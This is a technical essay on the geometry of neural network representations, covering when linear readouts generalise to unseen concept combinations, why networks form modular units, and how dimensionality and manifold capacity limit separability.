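The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. The vector from any weighted average of blue points to any weighted average of red points is the colour step plus some amount of the other concepts' steps. Since these other steps are perpendicular to the colour step, they can only make the vector longer. The shortest segment between the classes is therefore the colour step, which connects any two items that differ only in colour.

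A training set therefore needs only one pair of combinations for each concept that differ in that concept alone. A cross contains these pairs by construction. The larger sets must contain them too, because the combinations divide into 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in colour, so any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations must include both members of at least one pair. Without such pairs, even an ideal layout may not be enough. If the training set consists only of the red circle and the blue triangle, colour and shape are perfectly correlated, and in the upright square both readouts give the two unseen items a score of zero.

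Additive structure can therefore greatly reduce the number of combinations needed for learning. With 20 two-valued concepts, 21 well-chosen combinations are enough to learn readouts that work on all 1,048,576, because one starting point and 20 steps, one per concept, determine the whole representation. For k concepts with n values each, the number is 1 + k(n − 1), so for six concepts with ten values each, 55 of the million combinations are enough.

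### Leaving out the red circle

We compare three layouts of the same four items to show what each condition contributes. For each layout, we fit maximum-margin readouts to the red triangle, the blue circle and the blue triangle, then test them on the red circle.

In the one-hot layout, where each combination has its own unit, the only red training item is at (0, 1, 0, 0). The nearest point on the line between the two blue items is their midpoint, (0, 0, ½, ½). Using the difference between these two points as the weights and placing the threshold halfway gives the score

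colour = z₂ − ½z₃ − ½z₄ − ¼.

The red triangle scores ¾ and the two blue items score −¾. The red circle's own unit was inactive throughout training and has no weight, so the threshold alone determines its score of −¼, and the readout classifies it as blue. By symmetry, its shape score is also −¼, on the triangle side. The readouts therefore identify the one unseen item as a blue triangle, although all four items are separable.

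If we rescale the scores so that the training items get +1 and −1, the unseen item gets −⅓. In general, a readout fitted to one-hot points gives every unseen combination the same score, (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are the numbers of positive and negative training examples. It therefore assigns every unseen combination the value that was more common in training. If only one combination is missing from the full set, its correct value is always the rarer one, for every concept. With 20 concepts, readouts trained on 1,048,575 combinations would get all 20 concepts wrong on the last one. To guarantee correct answers everywhere with a one-hot code, the training set has to include all 2^k combinations.

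In the upright square, the red triangle is at (1, −1) and the nearest blue item, the blue triangle, is at (−1, −1). The colour readout is the first coordinate, and the shape readout is the second. The red circle, at (1, 1), scores 1 on both, so both readouts classify it correctly.

Additivity alone isn't enough, as a skewed layout shows. Suppose the blue triangle is at (0, 0), the step from blue to red is u = (1, 0), and the step from triangle to circle is v = (−1, 1). The red triangle is then at (1, 0), the blue circle at (−1, 1) and the red circle at u + v = (0, 1). The representation is additive, but its steps meet at 135 degrees. The blue item nearest to the red triangle is the blue triangle, so the colour score is 2x − 1, where x is the first coordinate. The red circle scores −1, the same as the blue triangle, because the shape step cancels the colour step's effect on the score. The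 shape score is −x + y − 1, where y is the second coordinate, so the red circle lies on the boundary.

| Layout | Colour score of the red circle | Shape score of the red circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | −⅓ | −⅓ | Read as a blue triangle |
| Upright square | 1 | 1 | Read as a red circle |
| Skewed parallelogram | −1 | 0 | Read as blue, shape undecided |

Colour and shape are both linearly separable in the skewed layout. The sum x + y is 1 for both red items and 0 for both blue ones, and y alone gives the shape. Gradient descent misses these readouts because it maximises the gap between the three training items. If we leave out the red triangle or the blue circle instead, it finds working readouts. The skewed layout would therefore get a partial score when averaged over the choice of left-out item, but it fails the theorem's transferability requirement.

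The missing point can also be calculated from the other three. Adding the red triangle and the blue circle and subtracting the blue triangle gives (0, 1), and a readout fitted to all four points makes no mistakes. Uselis and colleagues discuss this method for general additive representations, with any number of values per concept. The method must first recover the vector for each concept value, which is possible up to constant shifts between concepts, and then rebuild the unseen combinations before fitting the readouts. The skewed layout therefore contains enough information for transfer, but ordinary training by gradient descent needs the right angles.

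### How many dimensions the readouts need

Divisibility sets a minimum on the number of dimensions. Each two-valued concept contributes one flat boundary, and k boundaries in d dimensions divide the space into at most

(k choose 0) + (k choose 1) + … + (k choose d)

regions. If d is less than k, this sum is below 2^k, so at least one combination has no region. Three lines, for instance, divide a plane into at most seven regions, while three two-valued concepts have eight combinations. Hence d must be at least k. If the concepts have more values, restricting each of them to two gives the same bound.

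The bound is exact however many values each concept has. If each concept has its own axis, with its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on, a readout can score value j as 2jc − j², where c is a point's coordinate on that axis. This score equals c² − (j − c)², so it is highest when j = c. Six concepts with ten values each, a million combinations in all, fit into six dimensions this way.

Stricter requirements on the readout's scores raise the minimum number of dimensions. Uselis and colleagues show that if every correct value must get one fixed score and every incorrect value another, k concepts with n values each need at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions, or 55 in the same example. They also trained representations on synthetic data to see how few dimensions work in practice. The minimum was close to k with a loss that compares a concept's values with one another, and typically about 2k with a loss that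 treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question. Restricting the points to a sphere added roughly one dimension.

The bound d ≥ k follows from joint readability alone, so it also applies to representations without additive structure. It is also much smaller than the 2^k − 1 dimensions of the one-hot layout. The number of dimensions is limiting only if readouts must produce every dichotomy, or if there are more freely combining concepts than dimensions.

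### How much depends on exact stability

Joint readability does not imply additive structure, and Uselis and colleagues give several counterexamples. In one, two families of lines divide a plane into 64 regions for two concepts, such as colour and shape, with eight values each, or 196 regions for two concepts with 14 values each. A point can be anywhere within its region without affecting the classification, and adding nearly parallel lines can make some regions arbitrarily thin. No choice of colour and shape vectors then puts every point in the correct region. Increasing the number of values does not remove the problem.

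They also measure how far some perfectly separable layouts are from being additive, using the share of variation (R²) that a sum of one vector per concept can explain. An additive representation has an R² of 1. In a plane with two concepts, moving a few points within their regions lowers R² to 0.53. In three dimensions, where the points have more room, R² ranges from 0.32 to 0.83 in their examples.

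These counterexamples show that separability is too weak to force additivity. They do not show what happens if readouts must transfer but need not be stable, because nothing in them guarantees that a readout fitted to some of the points would work on the rest. The four coloured shapes can settle that for a small case. Start with the upright square and add a third coordinate of h for the red circle and the blue triangle and −h for the other two. Any h other than zero destroys the additive structure. If we again leave out the red circle, both readouts give it the score

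(1 − 2h²)/(1 + 2h²).

This is positive when h is below about 0.71, and by symmetry the same holds whichever item we leave out. Non-additive variation can therefore make up almost a fifth of the total without causing any errors. At h = 1 the layout is a regular tetrahedron and the score is −⅓, as in the one-hot calculation.

Transfer also works with some skew. If the layout is flat and the two steps have equal length, the readouts classify every left-out item correctly as long as the angle between the steps is strictly between 60 and 120 degrees. But any skew or height breaks exact stability, so an item that scores 1 when it is the only training example of its colour may score 0.7 when it is unseen. In these small examples, then, correct labels on new combinations require a representation that is roughly additive and roughly orthogonal. Both conditions must hold exactly only if the probabilities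 must be identical.

But the tolerance for skew can shrink quickly as concepts are added. Suppose there are 20 concepts whose steps have equal length and all meet at 92 degrees. If we train on a cross and test on the combination that differs from the anchor in every concept, the other 19 steps each lower the colour score by about 0.07, which together reduces a score of 1 to about −0.33. An angle that would be harmless with two concepts now causes an error on every concept. A larger training set could correct this, but learning from only 21 examples depends on angles very close to 90 degrees.

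Uselis and colleagues describe stability as an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work. Defining it by probabilities also creates a technical problem. When the training points are separable, the direction of the weights converges under gradient descent but their length keeps growing, so every probability drifts towards 0 or 1. In that limit, two readouts that give an input the same label also give it the same probability. The stability requirement is therefore strong enough for the proof only if we compare the readouts after rescaling them so that their outputs on the support vectors are +1 and −1.

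### Fixed encoders, two values and lists of concepts

The theorem assumes that the encoder stays fixed while the readouts train on one set of combinations after another. This matches a common use of pretrained networks. In image models like CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, the encoding of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" can serve as the weights of a readout. But an encoder normally trains once, on one dataset, and training it on different data would move the points. The theorem specifies the layout that readouts need. It does not establish whether training will produce that layout, or whether the encoder will put an unseen combination in the right place.

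*Beyond Decodability*, an earlier workshop abstract, reports that networks trained from scratch often have linearly decodable features without additive structure, and then fail on new combinations. Additive structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. In the synthetic experiments of Uselis and colleagues, additivity and orthogonality also emerged under standard losses, especially as the number of concepts grew. Diverse data may therefore help produce the additive structure that the theorem derives from the stability requirement, since an encoder exposed to many combinations is more likely to represent colour the same way across shapes. This is a conjecture about training, and the proof does not depend on it.

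Restricting concepts to two values is a more serious limitation. With two values, the readout needs only one score, so equal probabilities mean equal scores. With three or more, it compares several scores, and adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Stability therefore constrains the weights less, and the theorem does not automatically extend to this case. The general result for additive representations shows only that suitable readouts exist, not that gradient descent will find them. Uselis and colleagues adopt the many-valued version of the geometry as a natural extension when they examine pretrained models on data where one concept has 68 values.

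The theorem also assumes that every concept has a linear readout. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a representation can be a linear mixture of concepts that linear readouts cannot recover. This happens in superposition, when there are more concepts than dimensions. Recovering the concepts then takes a nonlinear method that relies on few of them being active at once. Such a representation may be additive and still violate divisibility, so the theorem does not apply to it.

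The theorem covers only part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument. They were concerned with thoughts whose parts stand in relations, whereas the theorem treats a combination as a list of concept values. The list "cat, person, lying on" is the same whether the cat is lying on the person or the person is lying on the cat. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that such a list leaves out how attributes attach to objects and how objects are arranged in space. A tensor product can represent these differences because it has separate vectors for the roles, but the theorem does not show that a network must use a tensor product.

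### Perpendicular directions without modules

The theorem does not require unit-level modularity. Its conditions concern only distances and angles between points, so the square still meets them when rotated by 45 degrees, although neither unit is then specific to colour or shape.

The theorem does imply a form of subspace modularity. Each two-valued concept changes the representation along a single direction, and the directions for different concepts are perpendicular. With 20 concepts and 500 units, each of the 20 directions could involve all 500 units.

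The theorem also places no condition on the network's connections. It depends on the encoder only through the points the encoder produces, so two networks that produce the same points either both meet the requirements or both fail them, even if one has separate pathways for colour and shape and the other connects every unit in each layer to every unit in the next. If networks do develop separate groups of units or separate pathways, something other than linear readability or transfer must explain why.

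## Why networks form modules, and what the modules add

A linear readout recovers colour and shape equally well from the upright square, where each unit carries one concept, and from the rotated square, where both units mix the two. Readout accuracy therefore doesn't favour either layout. The third position on structure attributes modules to other pressures, such as the energy used by activity, noise in the units, and the possible need to learn a new task after the first. The first theories below hold joint readability fixed and describe when unit-level modularity is the most efficient way to provide it.

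### Paying for activity

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues answer this question for a very simple network in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*. They treat each concept as a number, such as hue or size. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a baseline, and a linear readout must recover every number exactly. No activity may be negative, because a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. The best network that meets these conditions minimizes the average squared activity plus a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. A network is modular if each unit depends on at most one concept.

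The rotated square needs more activity than the upright one only because activity can't be negative. In the upright square, the coordinates are 1 and −1, so each unit needs a baseline of 1 and its activity is either 0 or 2. The average squared activity is 2 per unit, or 4 in total. In the rotated square, the coordinates go down to −√2, so each unit needs a baseline of √2. The average squared activity is then 3 per unit, or 6 in total. Rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, so nothing offsets the 50 percent increase in squared activity needed to carry the same information.

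Each unit needs a high baseline because of just one item. For a unit that adds colour and shape, that item is the blue triangle, where both concepts are at their minimum and the unit's activity is lowest. If the two minimums never occurred together, the baseline could be lower. We can see this by comparing two cases in which hue and size each take the values −1, 0 and 1. The first has the full grid of nine equally common combinations, and the second has only the five that remain after removing the corners.

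| Combinations that occur | Activity cost, one concept per unit | Activity cost, rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Four corners of the square | 4 | 6 |
| Full grid of nine | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| Grid without its corners | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Hue and size are uncorrelated in all three rows, but without the corners the mixed layout is much cheaper.

The general condition comes from comparing one mixed unit with the two pure units that could replace it. Take a unit with weights w₁ and w₂, and measure both concepts from their averages. The unit's average squared activity is the variance of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ plus its squared baseline. The two pure units have the same variances without the correlation term, but they need two baselines. They are cheaper if

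(min of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂c > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)²,

where c is the covariance of the two concepts, and each concept's sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from the average than its maximum. Dorrell and colleagues prove that the best network is modular exactly when this holds for every mixture of the two concepts, and they give a similar inequality for larger numbers of concepts. The constant λ drops out.

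If the inequality holds for every mixture, splitting each mixed unit into pure ones lowers the activity penalty, and it can't raise the weight penalty because perpendicular codes are the easiest to read. If the inequality fails for some mixture, the network can shift some activity from pure units to a unit with that mixture. This lowers the activity penalty in proportion to the amount shifted, but raises the weight penalty only in proportion to the square of that amount, so a small enough shift always reduces the total.

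Now suppose that both concepts run from −1 to 1 with an average of zero, and that all four corner combinations occur. The lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ is then −(|w₁| + |w₂|), and the inequality reduces to

|w₁w₂| + w₁w₂c > 0.

This is true for any correlation except a perfect one. Red circles and blue triangles could together make up 98 percent of the inputs, giving a correlation of 0.96, and the most efficient network would still use one unit for colour and one for shape. Earlier theory guaranteed modules only for statistically independent concepts.

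The condition also has a geometric form. If the concepts are uncorrelated and both run from −1 to 1, the best network is modular when the convex hull of the data contains a circle of radius 1. The full square contains this circle. The hull of the grid without its corners is a diamond that fits inside the circle, so the best network mixes the concepts. If the data fill the square evenly, we can trim all four corners equally until a regular octagon is left, removing about 17 percent of the area, before the best network starts to mix them. With correlated concepts, the circle becomes an ellipse that is stretched towards the rarer corners.

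Requiring exact recovery makes this result sharper than it would be in a real network. The readout has to be right for every combination, so even an extremely rare one can decide the layout. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network give up some accuracy for lower energy use, very improbable combinations no longer had this effect.

### Cutting corners

The theory concerns linear networks, so the interesting tests use nonlinear ones. In one, Dorrell and colleagues showed networks images with a single lit pixel. The networks had to report which region of the image the pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. Under the biological constraints, units set negative sums to zero and training penalised both activity and weights. When the two numbers were independent, the hidden units split into a group that carried "what" and a group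 that carried "where". They did not split in networks trained without these constraints.

The researchers then removed combinations from the grid. Removing corners made the units mix, and larger cuts made them mix more, but removing the whole diagonal did not make them mix. Correlations that left every corner in place also caused less mixing than a corner cut that created the same statistical dependence. The pattern was the same in a nonlinear network trained to reproduce its inputs and in an image model trained on rendered scenes. The image model had no explicit penalty on activity, but it limited each unit to a small set of values, which Dorrell and colleagues regard as an analogue of their constraints.

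When a recurrent network has to produce two cosine waves at once, whether its units separate the waves depends on how close the waves come to every combination of their highest and lowest values. If one wave is twice as fast as the other, the fast wave is at its highest whenever the slow one is at its highest or lowest. Two of the four combinations therefore never occur, and individual units mix the waves. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every possible pair of values, and each unit represents only one wave. The units also separate at a ratio such as 3:2, which leaves out many pairs of values but comes near enough to all four combinations.

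They also trained linear recurrent networks to track both their own position in a room and their displacement from a reward. The reward could be anywhere in some rooms, but was always at one of two fixed places in others. The position and reward units stayed separate as the share of rooms with fixed reward places rose, and mixed only when every room was of this kind. A few rooms where the reward could be anywhere were enough to keep the modules, as the range condition predicts.

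In another simulation, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but covered the full range of combinations. Every unit encoded one object. But an experimenter who knew of only two objects would have found units that seemed to respond to both, because the units for the third object correlated with the positions of the other two. This could explain some reports of mixed selectivity, though Dorrell and colleagues do not think it explains all of them. In their theory, real mixing can also save energy, which is a reason for it unrelated to extra dichotomies.

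### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can penalise activity in the same way. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions of four separate inputs. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 units, and every unit could connect to every unit in the next layer. Most solutions to this modular task are not themselves modular, because early layers can mix the inputs in any way that later layers can undo. A solution counts as modular here if the network's weights divide its connections into four groups.

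The units did not form four groups when they were noiseless, or when the noise had the same strength at every level of activity. Four groups did appear when the noise grew with activity, as it does in real neurons. This happened whether the variance of the noise was proportional to activity (Poisson-like noise) or to squared activity (multiplicative noise).

The coloured shapes example shows why the type of noise matters. Noise in a unit reaches the output through the unit's outgoing weights, so the expected squared error is the sum over units of the noise variance times the squared outgoing weights. With noise of constant strength, the upright and rotated squares have the same error, because rotation preserves the total of the squared weights. With Poisson-like noise, the rotated square has about 1.4 times the error of the upright one, because its units have higher baselines. With multiplicative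 noise the ratio is 1.5, the same as in the energy calculation.

Qian and colleagues turned this error term into a training penalty that requires no actual noise. For each unit, it multiplies squared activity by the squared outgoing weights. This penalty produced modules in deep networks. A penalty on activity alone also produced them, but it permanently silenced some units. The usual penalty on squared weights produced no modules. Units whose output levels off at high input formed weaker modules than units whose output keeps rising.

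The penalised networks also kept four separate streams except where the task required mixing. One version of the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the four functions, and the networks mixed only in the first layer. Another required combining two of the outputs afterwards, and the networks mixed only in the last layer.

These modules have drawbacks. In small networks, stronger noise produced clearer modules but larger errors, and the main experiments used a noise level near the balance point. A more serious problem is the amount of data required. A network can learn that an output doesn't depend on an input only if it has training examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate it at around D·m^D for D inputs, where m is the number needed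 for one. If m is 10, four inputs would take about 40,000 examples. If it were already known which input belonged to which output, about 10 examples would be enough to fit all four functions, since every example contains a value for each.

Modules made the networks more robust to noise. A non-modular network can give the right answer even when its output depends on irrelevant inputs, as long as their contributions cancel, but noise in the units disrupts the cancellation. When Qian and colleagues added multiplicative noise at test time, networks trained with their penalty made smaller errors than networks trained with the ordinary weight penalty, but only once there was enough training data for modules to form. They also report that networks built with separate channels from the start learn compositional functions faster and extrapolate well beyond their training data. Because those channels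 were built in, this is evidence that having the right modules helps, not that networks can find them.

### Tasks that depend on context

The modules described so far each handle one concept, but a module can also handle one situation. A shopper should pick a ripe banana to eat now and an unripe one to eat later in the week. The right choice is therefore an exclusive-or of context and ripeness, which no linear readout can produce from an additive representation. The network has to add dimensions, and modules are one way to do that. Some units can be active only when the banana is for now, and others only when it is for later. A readout can then give ripeness a positive weight in the first group and a negative weight in the second.

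These units have nonlinear mixed selectivity, but the mixing adds relatively few dimensions. With ten two-valued concepts and two contexts, a modular representation needs 21 dimensions (ten per context and one to tell the contexts apart), while a representation in which every dichotomy is separable needs 2,047.

In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) asked when networks arrive at the economical solution. Their networks had one hidden layer and typically received three concepts relevant to the decision, two context signals and four irrelevant concepts. Each network learned one to 20 tasks, and in each task the rule for classifying the inputs changed with the context. They also varied the form of the input, from one where each concept had its own dimension to one where each input unit responded to a particular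 combination of concepts.

Unit-level modules formed only when the input was low-dimensional, whatever the number of tasks. With high-dimensional input, networks that learned a few tasks had no modular structure, while those that learned many tasks used distinct subspaces for the two contexts but did not divide the units between them. The later version of the study, *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), keeps the conclusion about low-dimensional input and extends it from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally. Neither version needed limits on wiring for modules to form.

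The network doesn't need modules when its input is high-dimensional, because the tasks are already linearly separable in the input. If the input is low-dimensional, the hidden layer has to break the problem up. With only one task, there may be several ways to do this, such as splitting the inputs by another concept and solving each half separately. Each additional task rules out some of these splits, but splitting by context always works because every task is linear within a context.

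Whether the split runs between units or only between subspaces seems to depend on which part of the input the network learns from faster. Johnston and Fusi divided their inputs into a low-dimensional part and an unstructured part and trained separate networks on each. The full network began to lose its unit-level modules at about the point where the unstructured part became faster to learn from. Adding irrelevant concepts slowed learning from the unstructured part and so preserved the modules for longer.

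Low-dimensional inputs, which produce modules, sped up learning of a further task in the familiar contexts and helped with a new context that shared its rules with an old one. When the new context had unrelated rules, networks learned faster with the highest-dimensional inputs than with the low-dimensional ones, though the pattern across all settings was less regular. The experiment varied the inputs and not the modules directly, so low-dimensional inputs might speed up learning by themselves, with the modules as a by-product.

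### Learning A, then B, then A again

*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen et al., 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano et al., 2026) remove that ambiguity by building modules into the networks. Both studies trained recurrent networks on task A, then on task B, and then tested them on A again. A network that learns tasks in sequence often overwrites what it learned earlier, and separate modules are an obvious way to protect against this.

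In each task, the network saw one of six plants and had to give the plant's position on a dial in summer and in winter. The two positions differed by a fixed angle, which was the task's rule. Task B used new plants, and its rule was identical to task A's ("same"), slightly different ("near") or very different ("far"). One architecture had a single group of 50 recurrent units. The other had two groups of 25 with a shared readout, and each group received the inputs of only one task.

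Korte and colleagues varied the dimension of the representation by multiplying the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. Large initial weights lead to lazy learning, while small ones encourage rich learning, which usually produces representations with fewer dimensions. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (2022) explains that in lazy learning the hidden layer expands the input through random projections, whereas in rich learning the hidden units develop structured representations that favour relevant features. Korte and colleagues trained about 3,050 networks, using five weight scales, two architectures and 305 sequences of trials from an earlier experiment with human participants.

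| Setting | Single network | Partitioned network |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent units | 50 | 2 × 25 |
| Recurrent and input weights | 3,100 | 1,850 |
| Tasks A and B when first learned | Near-perfect accuracy | Near-perfect accuracy |
| Return to A, large initial weights | Little interference | Little interference |
| Return to A, small initial weights, "far" rule | Clear loss of accuracy | Accuracy stays high |

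Interference here means the extent to which winter answers at the retest follow B's rule instead of A's. The architectures performed about equally well and arranged the tasks similarly in the high-dimensional regime, but the single network showed far more interference in the low-dimensional regime. Korte and colleagues also report that in the partitioned network, the angle between the directions that the two tasks occupied grew with the difference between their rules, so tasks with the same rule overlapped and tasks with very different rules were close to perpendicular. This pattern was weaker in the single network.

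The protection of task A follows largely from the network's design. While the partitioned network learns task B, the group for task A receives no input and stays at zero, so gradient descent leaves its internal and readout weights unchanged. The two tasks share only four trainable numbers, the baselines of the output units, so learning B can hardly disturb A. The benefit was weaker in a variant where both groups received all the inputs, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the inputs are routed.

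The geometric result has a different problem, which is that the graded angles can't arise from the architecture as the equations define it. If each task activates only its own group of units, the two tasks' directions lie in separate coordinates and must be perpendicular whatever their rules. Korte and colleagues also describe the measurement in two ways, once as the largest angle between groups of inputs sorted by feature and once as the smallest angle between groups sorted by task. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the behaviour of the single network is the more informative result. Without modules, it kept A and B apart when its representation had many dimensions but not when it had few. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimensionality, because the scale of the initial weights also changes how training proceeds, as Korte and colleagues acknowledge.

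Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, found in a small artificial network that structural modules do not in general guarantee specialised functions. Specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable.

### Sparse wiring and changing goals

Engineers can also encourage separation by limiting the number of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections, and then removed the parts of each trained model that it didn't need for a simple task. The circuits that remained were small enough for a person to follow, and many of their units matched recognisable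 concepts. Sparser models were less capable at a given size. Larger models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A short circuit for one task is easier for people to understand, but it may still share units with the circuits for other tasks.

Biologists expect modules for a different reason, which is that modules make organisms easier to change. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of logic circuits with four inputs. The goal was to compute the exclusive-or of the first two inputs and of the last two, then combine the results, and every 20 generations it switched between combining them with "and" and with "or". The circuits evolved separate modules for the two exclusive-ors and could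 adapt to each switch with a few changes. Under a fixed goal, evolution usually found circuits without modules. John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, uses the term "selection theorem" for results about what kind of structure a process such as evolution or training will favour in a given class of environments. The circuit experiment suggests one such theorem, that goals which vary in a modular way select for modular systems.

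Besides changing goals, the need to tolerate errors may also cause networks to form modules. Qian and colleagues cite work in which logic networks evolved towards modular solutions because they had to compute correctly even when random errors flipped their bits.

The evolvability argument is about separability under intervention. As with silencing, a mutation or training step that alters one unit's incoming weights affects only one concept in the upright square but both in the rotated one. A designer could change only colour in the rotated square by adjusting several weights together along the colour direction, but random mutations aren't coordinated in this way. Unit-level modules therefore help a process that changes one part at a time more than one that can move in any direction. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so the argument from evolution applies only partly to trained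 networks.

Modules are still not necessary for separability. In the experiments on noise, networks without modules learned the four functions. Johnston and Fusi found that networks with unstructured representations could solve context-dependent tasks, and Korte and colleagues' single network learned both of its tasks almost perfectly before the return to task A. Kashtan and Alon's fixed-goal circuits also computed the right answer. Sometimes a mixed code is even the most efficient readable one. For the grid without its corners, a modular network would use more resources for the same separability.

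## How far dimension goes when concepts are many and varied

A mixed code can be as readable as a modular one, and by Cover's theorem it doesn't even need additive structure if the layer has enough dimensions. Without this structure, the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of concept combinations. Each added two-valued concept doubles the number of combinations, so an unstructured layer soon has too few dimensions.

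### The dimension budget

Here "separable" means that the concepts are jointly readable on all 2^k combinations. We calculated the following figures from Cover's formula; they are not published results. If a layer places each combination at random, regardless of its colour, shape or anything else, the division into red and blue is no easier to read than a random labelling. A flat boundary then has an even chance of separating red from blue when there are two points per dimension, which means about 2^(k−1) dimensions for k concepts. An additive layout needs only k dimensions, one for each concept.

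| Two-valued concepts | Combinations | Dimensions, random layout | Dimensions, additive layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 10 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 16,384 | 15 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 20 |

The layers of large language models have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions, enough for about 12 to 16 concepts under random placement. Ten million neurons would be enough for 24, even if every neuron added an independent dimension. Doubling the dimensions makes room for one more concept, whereas in an additive layout it makes room for twice as many. Dimension alone could therefore plausibly keep concepts separable in a laboratory task like the monkeys' memory task, which had 24 conditions, but not when a few dozen concepts vary freely.

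Concepts in the world don't vary freely, so separating them takes fewer dimensions. Only combinations that occur have to be represented, so 100,000 distinct inputs require about 50,000 dimensions, however many concepts describe them. Rare concepts also require fewer dimensions. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, note that a linear readout can separate many more random points when one of the two labels is rare. If only one point in a hundred has the concept, the standard formula gives about 20 points per dimension instead of two. This reduces the required dimensions about tenfold, but adding a dozen freely varying binary concepts multiplies the number of combinations by 4,096.

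### How much alignment is enough

An additive layout can tolerate a lot of distortion before any concept becomes unreadable. Suppose 20 concepts each have their own axis, with values at 1 and −1. If the point for each combination of values shifts by a random amount of less than 1 in either direction along each axis, it stays on the correct side of all 20 boundaries, so the readouts still make no errors. If the shifts are uniformly distributed over that range, a quarter of the variance is no longer additive.

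Spare dimensions allow even larger departures from additivity. If we add 480 units to the undistorted layout, each responding to every combination with a random 1 or −1, additive structure accounts for only 4 percent of the variance. All 20 concepts remain perfectly separable because a readout can give the added units zero weight. Joint readability in a limited number of dimensions therefore requires some alignment with the concepts, but not exact additivity.

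Learning the readouts from examples is harder, because it requires learning from the training data which units to ignore. One simple method uses the average red point minus the average blue point as the weights. In the layer of 500 units, this readout classifies about 58 percent of new combinations correctly after training on 21 random ones, 92 percent after 1,000 and nearly all after 10,000. A weak additive component can therefore support transfer if there are enough examples.

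The random nonlinear mixing that supporters of high dimension describe also lies between the two extremes. If a unit adds up many concepts with random weights and sets negative sums to zero, about 73 percent of its variance is still additive. A layer of such units keeps the additive layout of its input and adds dimensions to it, so it needs far fewer dimensions than the random layout in the table.

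*Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) reports a similar intermediate state in learned representations. Nearly every property tested was highly separable, but linear readouts could not reproduce its values exactly. Exact linear readout would be possible if the representation were additive with independent concept directions.

### When every class is a cloud

These calculations treat each combination as a single point, but photographs of a real object produce a cloud of points. Chung and colleagues asked how many such clouds a linear readout can separate, meaning that a flat boundary can divide the clouds according to a random two-class labelling.

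Variation within a class uses up dimensions because the readout has to be insensitive to it. Suppose the point representing a dog can move any distance along some direction u. If the readout's weights w have any component along u, a large enough movement will push the score across the threshold. So w·u must be 0, which leaves the readout one fewer dimension to use. With P clouds that each vary without limit in D directions of their own, the readout loses PD dimensions.

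In the remaining N − PD dimensions, each cloud shrinks to a single point, and Cover's count of separable labellings, C(P, N), applies again. Hence

C(P, N − PD) ≤ separable labellings of P clouds ≤ C(P, N).

For large N, the number of clouds that a readout can typically separate, divided by N, ranges from 2/(1 + 2D) for clouds of unlimited size to 2 for clouds that have shrunk to points. Chung and colleagues call this ratio the manifold capacity.

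In a 1,000-dimensional space, a readout can separate about 2,000 points, but only about 95 clouds that each extend without limit in ten directions. The readout has to ignore all 950 of those directions, which leaves only 50 dimensions for telling the clouds apart. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, worked out an intermediate case, in which the clouds are balls whose radius equals the distance of their centres from the origin. If each ball varies in D directions, the capacity is 2/(D + 1) balls per dimension, or about 182 balls when D is ten.

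The one-dimensional case shows where that formula comes from. A ball in one dimension is a line segment, and a segment lies entirely on one side of a flat boundary if both its ends do. At that radius, the two ends of a segment in a random direction are uncorrelated, so P segments are as hard to separate as 2P random points, and the capacity is one segment per dimension of the space. The capacity rises to two as the segments shrink to points and falls to two thirds as they lengthen without limit.

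Even small variation can greatly reduce capacity if it occurs in many directions. For balls with a small radius R (as a fraction of the centres' distance from the origin) and a large dimension D, Chung and colleagues show that separating the balls is like separating their centres with an extra margin of R√D. If R is 0.1 and D is 100, the margin is 1 and the capacity drops from 2 to about 0.52. With balls of this kind, the random layout for ten concepts would need about 2,000 dimensions instead of 512, and the one for 20 concepts would need about two million.

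Much of this loss of capacity comes from assuming that every cloud varies in its own directions. If a change of lighting moved every object's point in the same direction, the readout would have to ignore only that one direction for all the objects. If all the clouds shared the same ten directions of unlimited variation, a readout in 1,000 dimensions would have 990 left and could separate about 1,980 clouds, compared with 95 when each cloud has its own ten. Sharing these directions is a form of additive structure, with lighting and pose as additional concepts. It saves dimensions even if nobody wants to read out lighting or pose.

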